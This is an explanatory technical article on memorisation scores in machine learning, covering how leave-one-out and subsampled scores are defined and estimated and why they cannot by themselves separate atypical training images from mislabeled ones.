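# Memorisation scores and the difference between atypical and mislabeled training examples

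## What makes a training example hard: rarity, ambiguity and wrong labels

A memorisation score measures how much a machine-learning model's success on a training example depends on having that example in the training data. Examples with high scores are either unusual but correctly labeled, or mislabeled. Anyone cleaning a dataset needs to tell the two apart in order to keep the unusual examples and correct the wrong labels. The score alone can't distinguish them, partly because of how networks learn and partly because many different things can make an example hard.

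### Classifiers, labels and what a network can fit

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one class from a fixed list. A learning algorithm builds the classifier from a training set, a list of inputs paired with labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains this with CIFAR-10, a dataset of 60,000 small images (32 by 32 pixels) in ten classes, including airplanes, frogs and trucks. Researchers usually train on 50,000 images and hold back the other 10,000 as a test set. Training accuracy is the share of training images for which the classifier returns the label in the dataset, and test accuracy is the same share for test images. Only test accuracy estimates how well the classifier will do on new pictures from the same source.

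Both figures measure agreement with the *given label*, which is the label recorded in the dataset, whether or not it is correct. If a picture of a crab is labeled "lobster" in the dataset, a classifier that returns "crab" is marked wrong.

Most modern image classifiers are neural networks, functions with millions of numbers that training adjusts step by step until the outputs match the given labels. These networks can fit almost any labels, including random ones. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every label in the CIFAR-10 training set with a random one and trained standard networks on it. An Inception network, a common design for images, reached 100% training accuracy with both the random labels and the true ones. Its test accuracy was 85.75% after training on the true labels and 9.78% after training on the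 random ones, about what guessing among ten classes gives. On ImageNet, which has more than a million training photographs in 1,000 classes, a network fit 95.2% of the random labels without any tuning of its settings for the task. When the researchers randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the network still fit the whole training set, and test error rose with the share of random labels.

A network will therefore also fit the wrong labels in an ordinary dataset. We cannot tell from perfect training accuracy which labels follow from general patterns and which ones the network has memorised individually. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) puts typical training accuracy at 95 to 100%, in many cases with test accuracy of only 50 to 80%.

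### Kinds of hard example

Researchers loosely call an example hard when a network is slow to learn its given label, or cannot predict that label after training on only the other examples. *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar, 2024) surveyed the methods that score hardness and found that methods that seemed to have the same purpose measured different things, because the literature had never rigorously defined the term. Hardness has at least five causes worth separating.

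An *atypical* example has a correct label but few similar examples in the training set. *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a classifier that separates chairs from everything else. Ordinary chairs are numerous and look alike, so even a small training set contains several that resemble any new one. A rocking chair resembles only a few other examples, which differ from most chairs. The iron throne, the seat of swords from the television series *Game of Thrones*, resembles almost nothing else in the data, so although "chair" is the right label, the other images give a network little basis for predicting it. The paper also identifies a burning forest and a fallen bottle as atypical examples among the hardest real images in the CIFAR datasets.

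An *outlier* is rarer still, coming from a group so small that nothing like it is likely to appear again. Seedat and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a dog in a collection of handwritten digits, and use the word only for inputs that the source of the data could not have produced. Feldman also includes members of extremely rare groups. This wider sense is the useful one for memorisation, where the question is whether storing an example will help the model with a new one.

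An example is *ambiguous* when more than one label is defensible or its content is hard to make out. *Incremental Image Labeling via Iterative Refinement* (2023) describes a waterside scene that annotators could label either "seashore" or "lakeside", both of which are ImageNet classes. Pictures with several objects can be ambiguous too. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) show a desk photograph labeled "computer mouse" that also contains seven other objects with their own ImageNet classes, including a keyboard, a phone and a hoodie, so any of seven other labels would also be correct. They point out that the label given to such a picture typically comes from the search query that retrieved it, and often has nothing to do with which object stands out.

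*Complex* examples belong to a group that takes a richer model or more data to learn. In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) mixed CIFAR-10 photographs with MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The photographs are the complex examples. They are plentiful and nearly all correctly labeled before any errors are deliberately added, but telling a cat from a dog is harder than telling a 3 from a 7. This is the vaguest of the five kinds, and Maini and colleagues deliberately leave it mathematically imprecise.

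A *mislabeled* example has been given the wrong label. Some mistakes are obvious, such as the label "pier" on an ImageNet photograph of a suspension bridge, but most people would miss others. Volkov and colleagues changed the label on a picture of a desert snake from "Saharan horned viper" to "sidewinder". The two species look almost identical to non-experts, and the annotators confirmed the correction only after a reverse image search traced the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

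These kinds of hard example overlap. The snake picture is mislabeled, and the distinction needed to label it correctly is also complex. *Incremental Image Labeling via Iterative Refinement* mentions a birthday cake in the shape of a guitar, which ImageNet labels "acoustic guitar". That label is wrong, and the picture would be rare under any label. Feldman holds that in most benchmark datasets only relatively atypical examples are mislabeled. This is plausible, since annotators are more likely to make mistakes on odd pictures. If this is right, a mislabeled example will often still be atypical after its label is corrected.

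### Subpopulations and the long tail

Whether an example is rare depends on the group it is compared with. Feldman treats each class as a mixture of *subpopulations*, groups of examples similar enough that learning one helps to predict the others. The class "bird" contains many species, photographed close up, in foliage or against the sky, and each combination can form a subpopulation. Subpopulations depend on the features that the learning algorithm uses, which are often quite low-level, so they need not match any category that a person would name.

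In a *long-tailed* dataset, a few subpopulations are common and many are rare. A standard example is Zipf's law, where the frequency of the *i*-th most common group is proportional to 1/*i*. If 50,000 training examples are drawn from 50,000 such groups, the most common group supplies about 4,400 examples, the hundredth about 44, and the ten-thousandth fewer than one on average. Feldman calculates that about 17% of the examples would be *singletons*, the only members of their subpopulation in the training set. By the same arithmetic, roughly three quarters of the groups would not appear at all. Each rare group is negligible, but together they make up a sizeable part of the data, and of any test set from the same source. This is the starting point for Feldman's theory that good accuracy on such data requires memorising rare labels.

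Zipf's law is an idealisation. There is direct evidence for long tails within classes only where someone has added finer annotations. Feldman's main example is the SUN object detection benchmark, where the number of examples per object class has a long tail, and so do the ways a bus or a person is partly hidden from view.

Rarity within a class also differs from class imbalance, where a whole class has few examples. In their survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) separate the two and add label noise as a third level. Their example is the class "lobster" in CIFAR-100, a relative of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. The tail of this class includes both an atypical picture, in which a lobster is hard to make out against a cluttered background, and a mislabeled picture of a crab.

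### How labels go wrong, and how often

Label errors are *random* when every wrong class is equally likely. In a dataset with *k* classes, a mislabeled example then has probability 1/(*k* − 1) of getting any particular wrong label, so a mislabeled horse in CIFAR-10 is labeled "ship" one time in nine. *Class-dependent* errors depend on the true class. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) gives the example of a tiger, which is more likely to be mislabeled "cheetah" than "CD player". Errors can also depend on the particular image, and they are *systematic* in the strongest sense when similar images get the same wrong label.

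*Robust and On-the-fly Dataset Denoising for Image Classification* (2020) reports that many CIFAR-100 training images labeled "leopard" clearly show tigers and black panthers, although the dataset has a separate class for tigers. A black panther is a leopard or jaguar with a dark coat, so some of the panther images may be correctly labeled and only atypical.

Random label errors are easier to find than systematic ones, because a randomly mislabeled example has many correctly labeled neighbours with a different label, while a systematically mislabeled example has neighbours with the same wrong label. Yet Seedat and colleagues found that research on hardness scores has concentrated on uniform random errors, which are easy to create but not very realistic. The real errors in the benchmarks that Northcutt and colleagues checked were mainly systematic.

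Estimates of how many labels are wrong have risen as checking has become more thorough. Northcutt and colleagues used an algorithm to flag suspect labels in ten datasets, then showed each flagged example to five crowd workers and counted an error when fewer than three confirmed the given label. They estimated an average error rate of 3.3%, which is a lower bound because nobody checked the unflagged examples. Volkov and colleagues had a trained team annotate all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set from scratch, with suggestions from models, and found twice as many errors as the earlier study had found in that set. About 12% of the labels are wrong, including those of the 3.8% of images that contain no object from any ImageNet class. In addition, 33.3% of the images have more than one correct label.

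Even careful relabeling doesn't always settle which labels are wrong. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) compared the new ImageNet annotations with an older set from 2020. The two sets mark 11.1% and 15.7% of the original labels as wrong, and they agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images.

| Dataset | Content | Wrong labels | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, test set | handwritten digits | 0.15% | Northcutt and colleagues |
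| CIFAR-10, test set | small images, 10 classes | 0.8% | Guo |
| IMDB | film reviews | 2.9% | Northcutt and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100, test set | small images, 100 classes | 5.85% | Northcutt and colleagues |
| QuickDraw | quick sketches | 10.12% | Northcutt and colleagues |
| ImageNet, validation set | photographs, 1,000 classes | about 12% | Volkov and colleagues |

Label error rates can be far higher in text datasets. *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025) reports rates of 23.3%, 31.7% and 48.7% for three datasets of tweets, with the highest for hate speech. Part of this must be disagreement over definitions, because whether a slur counts as hate speech depends on who uses it and whether they are quoting someone. The evidence on memorisation is also limited because memorisation scores concern training examples, while most of these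 error counts come from test and validation sets. Volkov and colleagues make no claim about ImageNet's training set, which has a different mix of images from the validation set.

### Opposite remedies

Separating rare examples from mislabeled ones matters in practice because they call for opposite treatment. *A Tale Of Two Long Tails* (D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes them by whether more data would help. An unusual picture of a horse stops being a problem once the training set has enough pictures like it, so the remedy is to collect more of them or give the existing one more weight. Adding horse pictures doesn't fix a horse labeled "donkey", so the remedy is to correct the label, reduce the example's weight or remove it. Ambiguous pictures need a different remedy, such as the list of acceptable labels that Volkov and colleagues use.

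Confusing these cases harms both training and benchmarks. Some methods speed up training by concentrating on the examples with the largest errors, but D'souza and colleagues cite evidence that these methods perform worse when even a modest number of examples are corrupted. Benchmark builders have made a similar mistake by keeping the images that models get wrong, on the assumption that these are the difficult ones. Guo found that, of the ImageNet validation images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong, 61% had a wrong label and another 26% had a correct label but showed several labeled objects. Only 11% were correctly labeled images of a single object, the kind a benchmark builder would want. In ImageNet-Hard, a published benchmark built this way, 32% of the images taken from ImageNet have no correct label among the accepted answers.

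The opposite mistake is to treat every suspicious example as an error. Northcutt and colleagues describe one false alarm in which a picture correctly labeled "airplane" was taken from inside the cockpit, looking out over the runway. In the CIFAR-10 test set, their algorithm flagged 275 images, and crowd workers upheld the given label for 221 of them. Deleting all 275 without checking would have removed about four correctly labeled images for every mislabeled one.

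## The leave-one-out memorisation score and the prediction flip

Perfect training accuracy doesn't show which labels a network has memorised, so the memorisation score compares networks trained on the whole dataset with networks trained on the dataset minus one example. The score is the difference between how often the two groups predict that example's given label.

### The definition

Feldman defines the score of example *i* as

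mem(*A*, *S*, *i*) = Pr[*h*(*x*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ, with *h* from *A*(*S*)] − Pr[*h*(*x*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ, with *h* from *A*(*S*∖*i*)]

Here *S* is the training set, *x*ᵢ is the input of example *i* and *y*ᵢ is its given label. *S*∖*i* is *S* without example *i*. *A* is the learning algorithm, including the network design and every training setting, and *h* is the classifier it produces.

The probabilities come from randomness in the training algorithm. Training starts from random numbers and works through the data in small groups called batches, usually in random order. Two runs on the same data therefore produce different networks, which classify some images differently. For a fixed training set, we can only give the chance that a network trained on it will call a certain picture "lobster".

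Each probability lies between 0 and 1, so the score lies between −1 and 1. A score near 1 means that networks almost always return the given label if they trained on the example and almost never return it if they didn't. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give the example of a cat labeled "chair". A network can fit this label, but no network would call the cat a chair without training on that example. The iron throne, correctly labeled, could score just as high.

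An example scores near 0 if networks return its label whether or not they trained on it, as with an ordinary chair, or if they fail in both cases. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, applied the definition to models that predict the next word of a text, and found low scores of the second kind among the hardest documents. Many of these were badly formatted or in foreign languages, and even the models trained on them predicted them poorly.

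A negative score means that training on an example makes its given label less likely. An algorithm that always returns the rarest label in the training set can produce a negative score, since adding an example labeled "cat" makes that label less rare. Feldman expects practical algorithms to rarely give negative scores.

An example's score depends on the dataset and the algorithm, so the same picture can score high in a small dataset and low in a large one. There is also no natural cut-off above which a label counts as memorised. Feldman suggests a value such as 0.5, while Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, used 0.25.

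### The prediction flip

Some papers describe the score as a yes-or-no test. Maini and colleagues write that Feldman rates memorisation by whether an example's predicted class flips when the example is left out of training. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026) likewise calls an example memorised if the prediction is correct only when the training set includes it, and then gives a formula that uses probabilities.

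When the training algorithm has no randomness, the definition reduces to the yes-or-no version, because each probability must be 0 or 1. If the network returns the given label when trained with the example but not when trained without it, the score is 1, and this is a prediction flip. If it returns the label both times or neither time, the score is 0. If it returns the label only when trained without the example, the score is −1, but this cannot happen in a network that fits all its training labels.

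We can make training deterministic by fixing the model's initial parameters and the order of the data. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) do this in *MAGIC* to predict how one specific model would have behaved if trained on different data. They remove an example by giving it a weight of zero, which keeps the other examples in the same batches. Deleting it could shift later examples into different batches and bring back some of the variation between runs.

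A flip found this way is exact, but only for one seed, the number that fixes all the random choices, and another seed may give a different result. If we record 1 for a flip, −1 for the reverse and 0 otherwise, the average over all seeds is the memorisation score Feldman defined, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages. The result from a single seed is therefore a one-sample estimate of that score.

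The table uses invented results for four pictures of chairs to show what this loses. For each picture, ten networks are trained with it and ten without it, and each network in the first group shares a seed with one in the second.

| Picture | "Chair" when trained with it | "Chair" when trained without it | Seeds with a flip | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary chair | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 0 |
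| rocking chair | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 5 | 0.5 |
| iron throne | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9 | 0.9 |
| blurred chair | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 2, and 2 the other way | 0 |

Someone who tried only one seed would have an equal chance of finding the rocking chair memorised or not. If they found it memorised, they could not tell it from the iron throne. The prediction for the blurred chair would flip for one seed in five, although leaving the chair out makes no difference on average.

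This is a serious problem in real networks. Zhang and colleagues decided against training two models that differ in a single example because the randomness of individual runs obscured the effect. They instead trained 400 models per dataset, each on a random quarter of the documents. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) found that noise from the initial weights and batch composition often dominated the estimated effect of one training example on a prediction, and that this noise increased with model size.

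Ilyas and Engstrom split the error in predicting a model's output into a part that depends on the data and a part that comes from training randomness, which remains however well we know the data. If a model gets an example right with probability *p*, the second part is *p*(1 − *p*). This is largest at *p* = 0.5, so a single flip is least reliable for examples like the rocking chair.

The score is only an average. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that removing an example can change the spread of outcomes across runs without changing their mean. This cannot happen when the outcome is only right or wrong, because the chance of being right determines the whole distribution. But the score would miss a change in which wrong class the networks choose, and this could matter for finding the correct label.

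### One minus held-out accuracy

Held-out accuracy is the chance that networks trained without an example predict its given label, which is the second term of the definition. When a network fits every training label, the first term is 1 for every example, and the definition becomes

memorisation score = 1 − held-out accuracy

An image that 20% of networks get right without having trained on it scores 0.8. Ranking a dataset by memorisation is then the same as ranking it by held-out accuracy in reverse. Feldman and Zhang say this is the typical case, since a network can fit a hard-to-predict training example only by memorising its label.

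Accuracy here means agreement with the given label, so the memorisation score rises when a network that never trained on the mislabeled cat correctly calls it a cat.

If the fit is imperfect, the score is the error rate without the example minus the error rate with it. Suppose networks predict an example's label in 90% of runs when trained with the example and 20% when trained without it. The score is 0.7, slightly less than the 0.8 that held-out accuracy alone would give. The gap can be much larger in language models. Zhang and colleagues' models predicted 44.21% of tokens (words or pieces of words) correctly in their training documents from C4, a collection of web pages, and 27.90% in new ones. Documents of middling difficulty had the highest scores. Ranking by held-out accuracy alone would have put the hardest documents first, although the models had barely learned them.

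### The average score and the generalisation gap

Averaged over the training set, the first term of the definition is simply training accuracy. The average of the second term is leave-one-out accuracy. As Bachmann, Hofmann and Lucchi (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Leave-One-Out Error*, recount, statisticians have used this since the late 1960s to estimate how well a model will do on new data without setting aside a test set. It works because an example that a network has not trained on is, for that network, as good as a new one from the same source. Averaging over random draws of an *n*-example training set therefore gives

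expected average score = expected training accuracy − expected test accuracy after training on *n* − 1 examples

One example more or less hardly changes test accuracy, so the right-hand side is in practice the *generalisation gap*, the difference between training and test accuracy. (Feldman's lemma prints the two error rates in the opposite order, which would make the average negative. The next lemma in the paper implies the order used here.)

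The Inception network fit both the true and the random labels of CIFAR-10, with test accuracies of about 86% and 10% respectively. These accuracies imply average memorisation scores of about 0.14 for the true labels and about 0.90 for the random labels, almost all of which the network had to memorise.

For CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang trained ResNet50, a standard image network, on random subsets containing 70% of the training images, and it reached 72.3% test accuracy. If it fit all the images it trained on, the average score should be about 0.277, which adds up to about 13,850 over the 50,000 training images. They found 18,099 images with scores above 0.25. Even if every other image scored 0, these could average no more than about 0.77, so the group must include many partly memorised images. The same network reached 76.06% when it trained on all 50,000 images, which implies a lower average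 of 0.24, as fewer images depend on their own label when there is more data.

*Anatomy of a failure* uses the average score as a measure of a network's overall "memorization tendency", estimated from the hardest 5% of examples. Averaged over the whole training set, the score would in expectation equal the generalisation gap. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) report in *SoK*, a survey of definitions, that several earlier works defined memorisation as this gap. They object that such a measure cannot identify individual memorised examples. An average of 0.28 could mean that every image scores 0.28, or that 28% of them score 1 and the rest 0. Feldman's definition adds a way to divide the gap among the examples.

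### Influence, forgetting and verbatim recall

Feldman and Zhang define the *influence* of training example *i* on example *j* as the chance that a network gives *j* its label after training on *S*, minus the same chance after training on *S*∖*i*. The memorisation score is the influence of an example on itself, so many papers call it self-influence. Triantafillou and colleagues call the influence of one example on a different one "cross-influence".

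A training example with high self-influence may have little influence on other examples. In a collection of news articles, Zhang and colleagues found that a report about archaeologists in an Israeli cave had a self-influence of 0.378. Its influence on an identical copy in the validation set was also 0.378, as expected. A report on a recall of Butterball turkey had a self-influence of 0.209, but its influence on another outlet's story about the same recall was only 0.036.

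Forgetting events are a different measure with a similar purpose. Maini and colleagues describe a forgetting event as a drop in the network's accuracy on an example between two consecutive updates. Researchers count these events over a training run. The example stays in the training set throughout, so the count doesn't measure what the network would do if trained without it. The iron throne could have a memorisation score near 1 but no forgetting events, if the network learned it late and never forgot it. Feldman and Zhang say that the two notions are not directly related.

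In work on language models, "memorisation" often means that a model can reproduce training text word for word. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) calls this *extractable memorisation*, because someone can elicit the text by supplying its opening words. This definition doesn't require a comparison with a model trained without the text, so it can count text that the model could have produced without seeing it. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, note that many models can count from 1 to 1,000 and would not need to have seen that exact sequence.

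Repeating a text in the training data makes verbatim recall more likely but lowers the text's memorisation score, because the model can still learn it from the other copies when one is left out. Among about 38,000 news articles with near-duplicates, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.39 between the number of near-duplicates and the score.

Ghosh and colleagues showed the same reversal in a single experiment. They trained the language model Mistral-7B on an artificial language and followed three strings, one common, one less common and one rare. By a fixed standard of recall, the model memorised the common string first, after 6 passes through the data, and the others after 10 and 12. The order reversed when they compared the model's recall of each string with that of a model that had not trained on it. Common strings share more grammar rules with the rest of the data, so a model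 can learn much of them from other strings.

### Does the score measure memorisation?

Researchers still use these scores as a benchmark for other measures. For example, *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) evaluates a measure that takes less compute partly by its correlation with Feldman and Zhang's published scores for CIFAR-100. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) argue that the scores measure something other than memorisation.

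Their alternative gives each training image a second label, chosen at random and then fixed. An extra output layer, the random label prediction head, is trained to predict this label from the features that the network computes just before its normal output. Training on the random labels adjusts only this head, so it doesn't affect how the rest of the network learns its usual task. Because a random label is unrelated to the content of the image, the head can predict it better than chance only if the features retain details of that particular image.

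On CIFAR-100, with 10,000 possible random labels, each image's random-label accuracy, averaged over 50 training runs, had a correlation of 0.08 with its memorisation score. With so many images, this correlation is statistically distinguishable from zero, but it accounts for less than 1% of the variation. Noise does not explain the weak correlation, since repeated estimates of random-label accuracy correlated with each other at about 0.9. The distributions also differed in shape, with two separate peaks for memorisation scores and roughly a bell curve for random-label accuracy.

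Becker and colleagues conclude that "the Feldman score directly measures generalization". They argue that leaving out an image creates a validation set of one, and the score measures whether the network can generalise to it from the rest. As a counterexample, they describe two very similar images of the same class, unlike anything else in the data, which will not get high scores even if the network memorises both.

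The first point is correct for a network that fits all its training labels, because the score then depends only on held-out accuracy. It fails when the fit is imperfect, as one of their own experiments shows. They trained a network on ImageNet with 10% wrong labels and penalised it for features that let the head succeed. The network predicted fewer of the wrong labels on its training images, while its accuracy on the correctly labeled ones stayed high. Networks that never train on a mislabeled image rarely guess its wrong label, with or without the penalty, so held-out accuracy, a pure measure of generalisation, would have barely changed. The memorisation score would have fallen along with its first term.

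The low correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because Feldman's definition also applies to the random labels. No other image helps to predict a random label, so a head trained without the image would guess it about once in 10,000 tries. The random label's memorisation score is therefore almost equal to the random-label accuracy. In effect, Becker and colleagues compared the scores of two different labels for the same image. The random label's score measures whether the network keeps enough detail to attach an arbitrary label to the image, while the class label's score measures whether the network needed the image to learn its class. The features may keep plenty of detail about an ordinary chair even if the network could classify it without training on it.

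Random-label accuracy also depends on the head. Becker and colleagues found that a head with only 1,024 labels succeeded on small subsets of CIFAR-100 but not on the full training set. The network matters too, since the head failed on ImageNet when they attached it to an untrained network.

Feldman's version is better suited to finding label errors, because the given label is what matters there. Ghosh and colleagues also defend subtracting what a model could have learned from other data, and would subtract more. Feldman's comparison, applied during training, compares a model with one trained for equally long without the example. Ghosh and colleagues instead use the best result the second model reaches at any point, because it may do well on the missing example early on and worse later, as it begins to memorise other data. Their measure never exceeds Feldman's.

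The counterexample of the two similar images is harder to dismiss. If either image is enough to teach the network the label of both, leaving out one changes nothing and both score about 0. The usual way of estimating the score reduces this problem because it leaves out a random 30% of the data at once. When one image is left out, the other is also left out in about 30% of runs, so each scores roughly 0.3.

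Zhang and colleagues regard the score's insensitivity to duplicates as a virtue, because they want to pick out information that only one document contains. This is a fair defence of the score as a measure of dependence on a single example. But a low score is not evidence that the network learned a general rule, because the network may have stored a small group of examples together. To find out, we would have to leave out the whole group. Mislabeled examples can also get low scores this way. If a dataset contains the same picture twice with the same wrong label, the network can learn that label from either copy, so both can score near zero.

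## Estimating the score without retraining for every example

Computing leave-one-out memorisation scores directly takes too many training runs for any large dataset. To estimate how often networks predict an example's label without training on it, we have to train several networks without that example and count how many predict the label. The error of this estimate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, so a standard deviation of σ takes on the order of 1/σ² runs for each example. Feldman and Zhang estimate that *n* examples need about *n*/σ² runs, or five million for 50,000 examples at σ = 0.1. Their CIFAR-100 networks each took about four hours to train on one graphics processor (GPU), so five million runs would take more than 2,000 years on one GPU.

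### The subset algorithm

Their solution is to leave out many examples at once. Each network then counts as trained "without" every example it missed and "with" every example it saw. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Draw *t* random subsets of the training set, each containing *m* = 0.7*n* examples (35,000 of the 50,000 in CIFAR-100).
2. Train one network on each subset.
3. Run every network on all *n* examples and record whether it returns the given label.
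4. For each example, take the share of correct answers among the networks that trained on it, and subtract the share among those that did not.

Feldman and Zhang used 4,000 networks for CIFAR-100 and for MNIST, and 2,000 for ImageNet. With 4,000 networks, about 2,800 are trained on subsets that include a given image and about 1,200 on subsets that don't. If 2,772 of the networks trained with the image and 240 of those trained without it predict its label, the estimated score is 0.99 − 0.20 = 0.79. The same networks can also be used to estimate the influence of each training example on each test example, by using the test example's label in steps 3 and 4.

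The number of runs no longer depends on the size of the dataset. Feldman and Zhang prove that

expected squared error ≤ 1/(*pt*) + 1/((1 − *p*)*t*) + e^(−*pt*/16)/2

where *p* is the smaller of *m*/*n* and 1 − *m*/*n*, here 0.3. The first two terms come from having only a limited number of networks on each side of the comparison. The third covers the risk that an example falls inside or outside too few subsets, and it is negligible here. For *t* = 4,000 the bound is 1/1,200 + 1/2,800, or about 0.0012, which means a standard deviation of at most about 0.035. For *t* = 2,000 it is about 0.049.

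The real error is smaller because the proof uses half of the networks for each side of the comparison, while Feldman and Zhang used all of them for both. The proof also allows for an unlucky draw of subsets. For 2,800 and 1,200 independent runs, the standard deviation is at most about 0.017, which it reaches only if both groups of networks are right half the time. For the image in the example above, it would be about 0.012. It is therefore hard to distinguish scores of 0.79 and 0.81, though not 0.3 and 0.8.

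### What subsampling changes

The bound limits how far the estimate can be from the *subsampled score*, which is the memorisation score averaged over random subsets of the training set. This score differs from the leave-one-out score for the full dataset, and more training runs do not reduce that difference. Larger subsets would reduce it, but fewer networks would then be trained without any given example. Feldman and Zhang chose subsets containing 70% of the training set as a compromise.

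A toy case shows how much the subsampled score can differ from the leave-one-out score. Suppose *k* examples are interchangeable, so that a network trained on any one of them gets them all right and a network trained on none gets them all wrong. If *k* is 2 or more, every example in the group has a leave-one-out score of 0. In the subset algorithm, an example's presence matters only when the other *k* − 1 are all missing, and each is missing with probability 0.3. The subsampled score is therefore about 0.3^(*k*−1), which is 1 for a singleton, 0.3 for a member of a pair and 0.09 for a member of a trio. With Feldman and Zhang's threshold of 0.25, both members of a pair count as memorised, but the members of a trio do not.

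The difference can be larger if one similar example is not enough. Suppose a network must train on two members of a group of three to get the third right. The leave-one-out score is still 0, because the other two are always in the training set. In a random 70% subset, both are present only 49% of the time, so the subsampled score is about 0.51. Subsampling thus raises the scores of small groups that have barely enough members. This mostly helps in finding wrong labels, since a mislabeled picture that occurs twice no longer disappears from the list. But a published score of 0.3 could belong to either a partly memorised singleton or one of a pair.

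Kozal, Wasilewski and colleagues (2025), in *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?*, compared subsampled scores with leave-one-out scores on 150 randomly chosen CIFAR-100 images. They estimated the subsampled scores from 250 networks, each trained on half of the data. At ten minutes a run, this takes less than two days on one GPU. For the leave-one-out scores, they left out the 150 images one at a time and retrained. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.76, and the rank correlation, which compares only the order of the images, was 0.71.

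Both sets of scores were noisy. Feldman and Zhang's bound allows a standard deviation of about 0.13 for 250 networks. Kozal and colleagues trained only one network for each omitted image and one on the full dataset, so their scores are single-seed estimates with the same weakness as a prediction flip. This kind of noise lowers a correlation, so the underlying quantities probably have a correlation above 0.76. The experiment is too small to show how much of the remaining disagreement comes from small groups of similar images.

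### Agreement between runs and architectures

We could learn little about the data from scores that changed with every repeat of the procedure or choice of network design. Feldman and Zhang tested the scores' stability on CIFAR-100, using 2,000 networks per estimate. They compared estimates from one set of ResNet50 runs with those from a second, independent set and from ResNet18, Inception and DenseNet100. At each threshold, they measured the overlap between the two sets of examples scoring above it using the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of examples in both sets divided by the number in either. They also averaged the difference between the two estimates over these examples.

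The two ResNet50 estimates were highly consistent. The overlap between the sets of examples scoring above a threshold fell only when the threshold was near 1. The scores barely differed there, but the sets are so small that a few examples crossing the threshold change the ratio. Influence estimates were less stable, because a strong influence on a single test example is rare and some pairs are selected by chance. Two runs picked 1,095 and 1,062 high-influence pairs, and about 82% of each set also appeared in the other.

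Scores from different architectures also agreed well, and they differed most where the architectures' accuracies differed most. This is expected because a less accurate network that still fits all its training labels must have higher scores on average. Kozal and colleagues found larger shifts with depth. Scores fell significantly from ResNet18 to ResNet34 and ResNet50, although both deeper networks overfitted in their experiments.

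The order of the examples seems more stable than their scores. Jiang and colleagues computed a closely related score on CIFAR-10 with Inception, ResNet-18 and two versions of VGG, and the rank correlations with the Inception scores were all above 0.91. They suggest the agreement may be so high because these networks are not very different. All of them are convolutional, meaning that they scan an image with small filters. Jiang and colleagues left newer designs without convolutions to future work.

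### Why retraining the last layer fails

Training whole networks takes most of the computation, so Feldman and Zhang tried retraining only the last layer. They trained one ResNet50 on all of CIFAR-100 and stored the features it computed for each image just before its final layer. For each of 4,000 random subsets, they trained only a new final layer on the stored features, which was 720 times faster than training the full network. This layer has more than 200,000 adjustable numbers, so it seemed large enough to memorise labels on its own.

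Only 38 images scored above 0.25 with the shortcut, compared with 18,099 with full networks. Feldman and Zhang conclude that most memorisation happens in the earlier layers. By the time a memorised image reaches the last layer, its features already resemble those of other images with the same label.

The test accuracies support the same explanation. Full networks trained on 70% of the data reached 72.3%, while the retrained final layers reached 75.8%, nearly matching the 75.9% of the network trained on all the data. Leaving out 30% of the data barely affected the new layers because the features already contained what the first network had learned from those images and their labels. So even the layers retrained without an example used features that had been learned from it. Any method that reuses features from a network trained on the full dataset has the same problem.

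*Turn-over dropout* is meant to estimate, from a single network, how training on an example changes the loss (a measure of error) on it. In *Understanding Memorization from the Perspective of Optimization via Efficient Influence Estimation*, Liu, Lin and Jaggi (2021) assign each training example a fixed selection of the network's units, and the example updates only those units. Its score is the loss on that example when only the other units are used, minus the loss when only the selected units are used. Other examples train units from both groups together, so some information can still pass between the groups. Liu and colleagues gave 20,000 MNIST training images random labels and found that these images had higher scores than the rest. A useful estimate must pass this test, but passing it does not show that the method ranks correctly labeled images as full retraining would.

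### The consistency profile and the C-score

Feldman and Zhang fixed the subset size at 70%. Jiang and colleagues instead varied it, and asked how much data a network needs before it can predict an example that it has not trained on. For an input *x* with given label *y*, they define the *consistency profile* as

*C*ₙ(*x*, *y*) = average over training sets *D* of size *n* of Pr[*f*(*x*; *D* without (*x*, *y*)) = *y*]

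where *f*(*x*; *D*) is the prediction for *x* of a network trained on *D*. This is held-out accuracy on one example as a function of *n*. An ordinary chair reaches a high value with little data, while the iron throne may stay near zero even with a lot. The *consistency score*, or C-score, is the average of the profile over all sizes. High C-scores belong to regular examples and low ones to irregular examples, so the scale runs in the opposite direction to memorisation.

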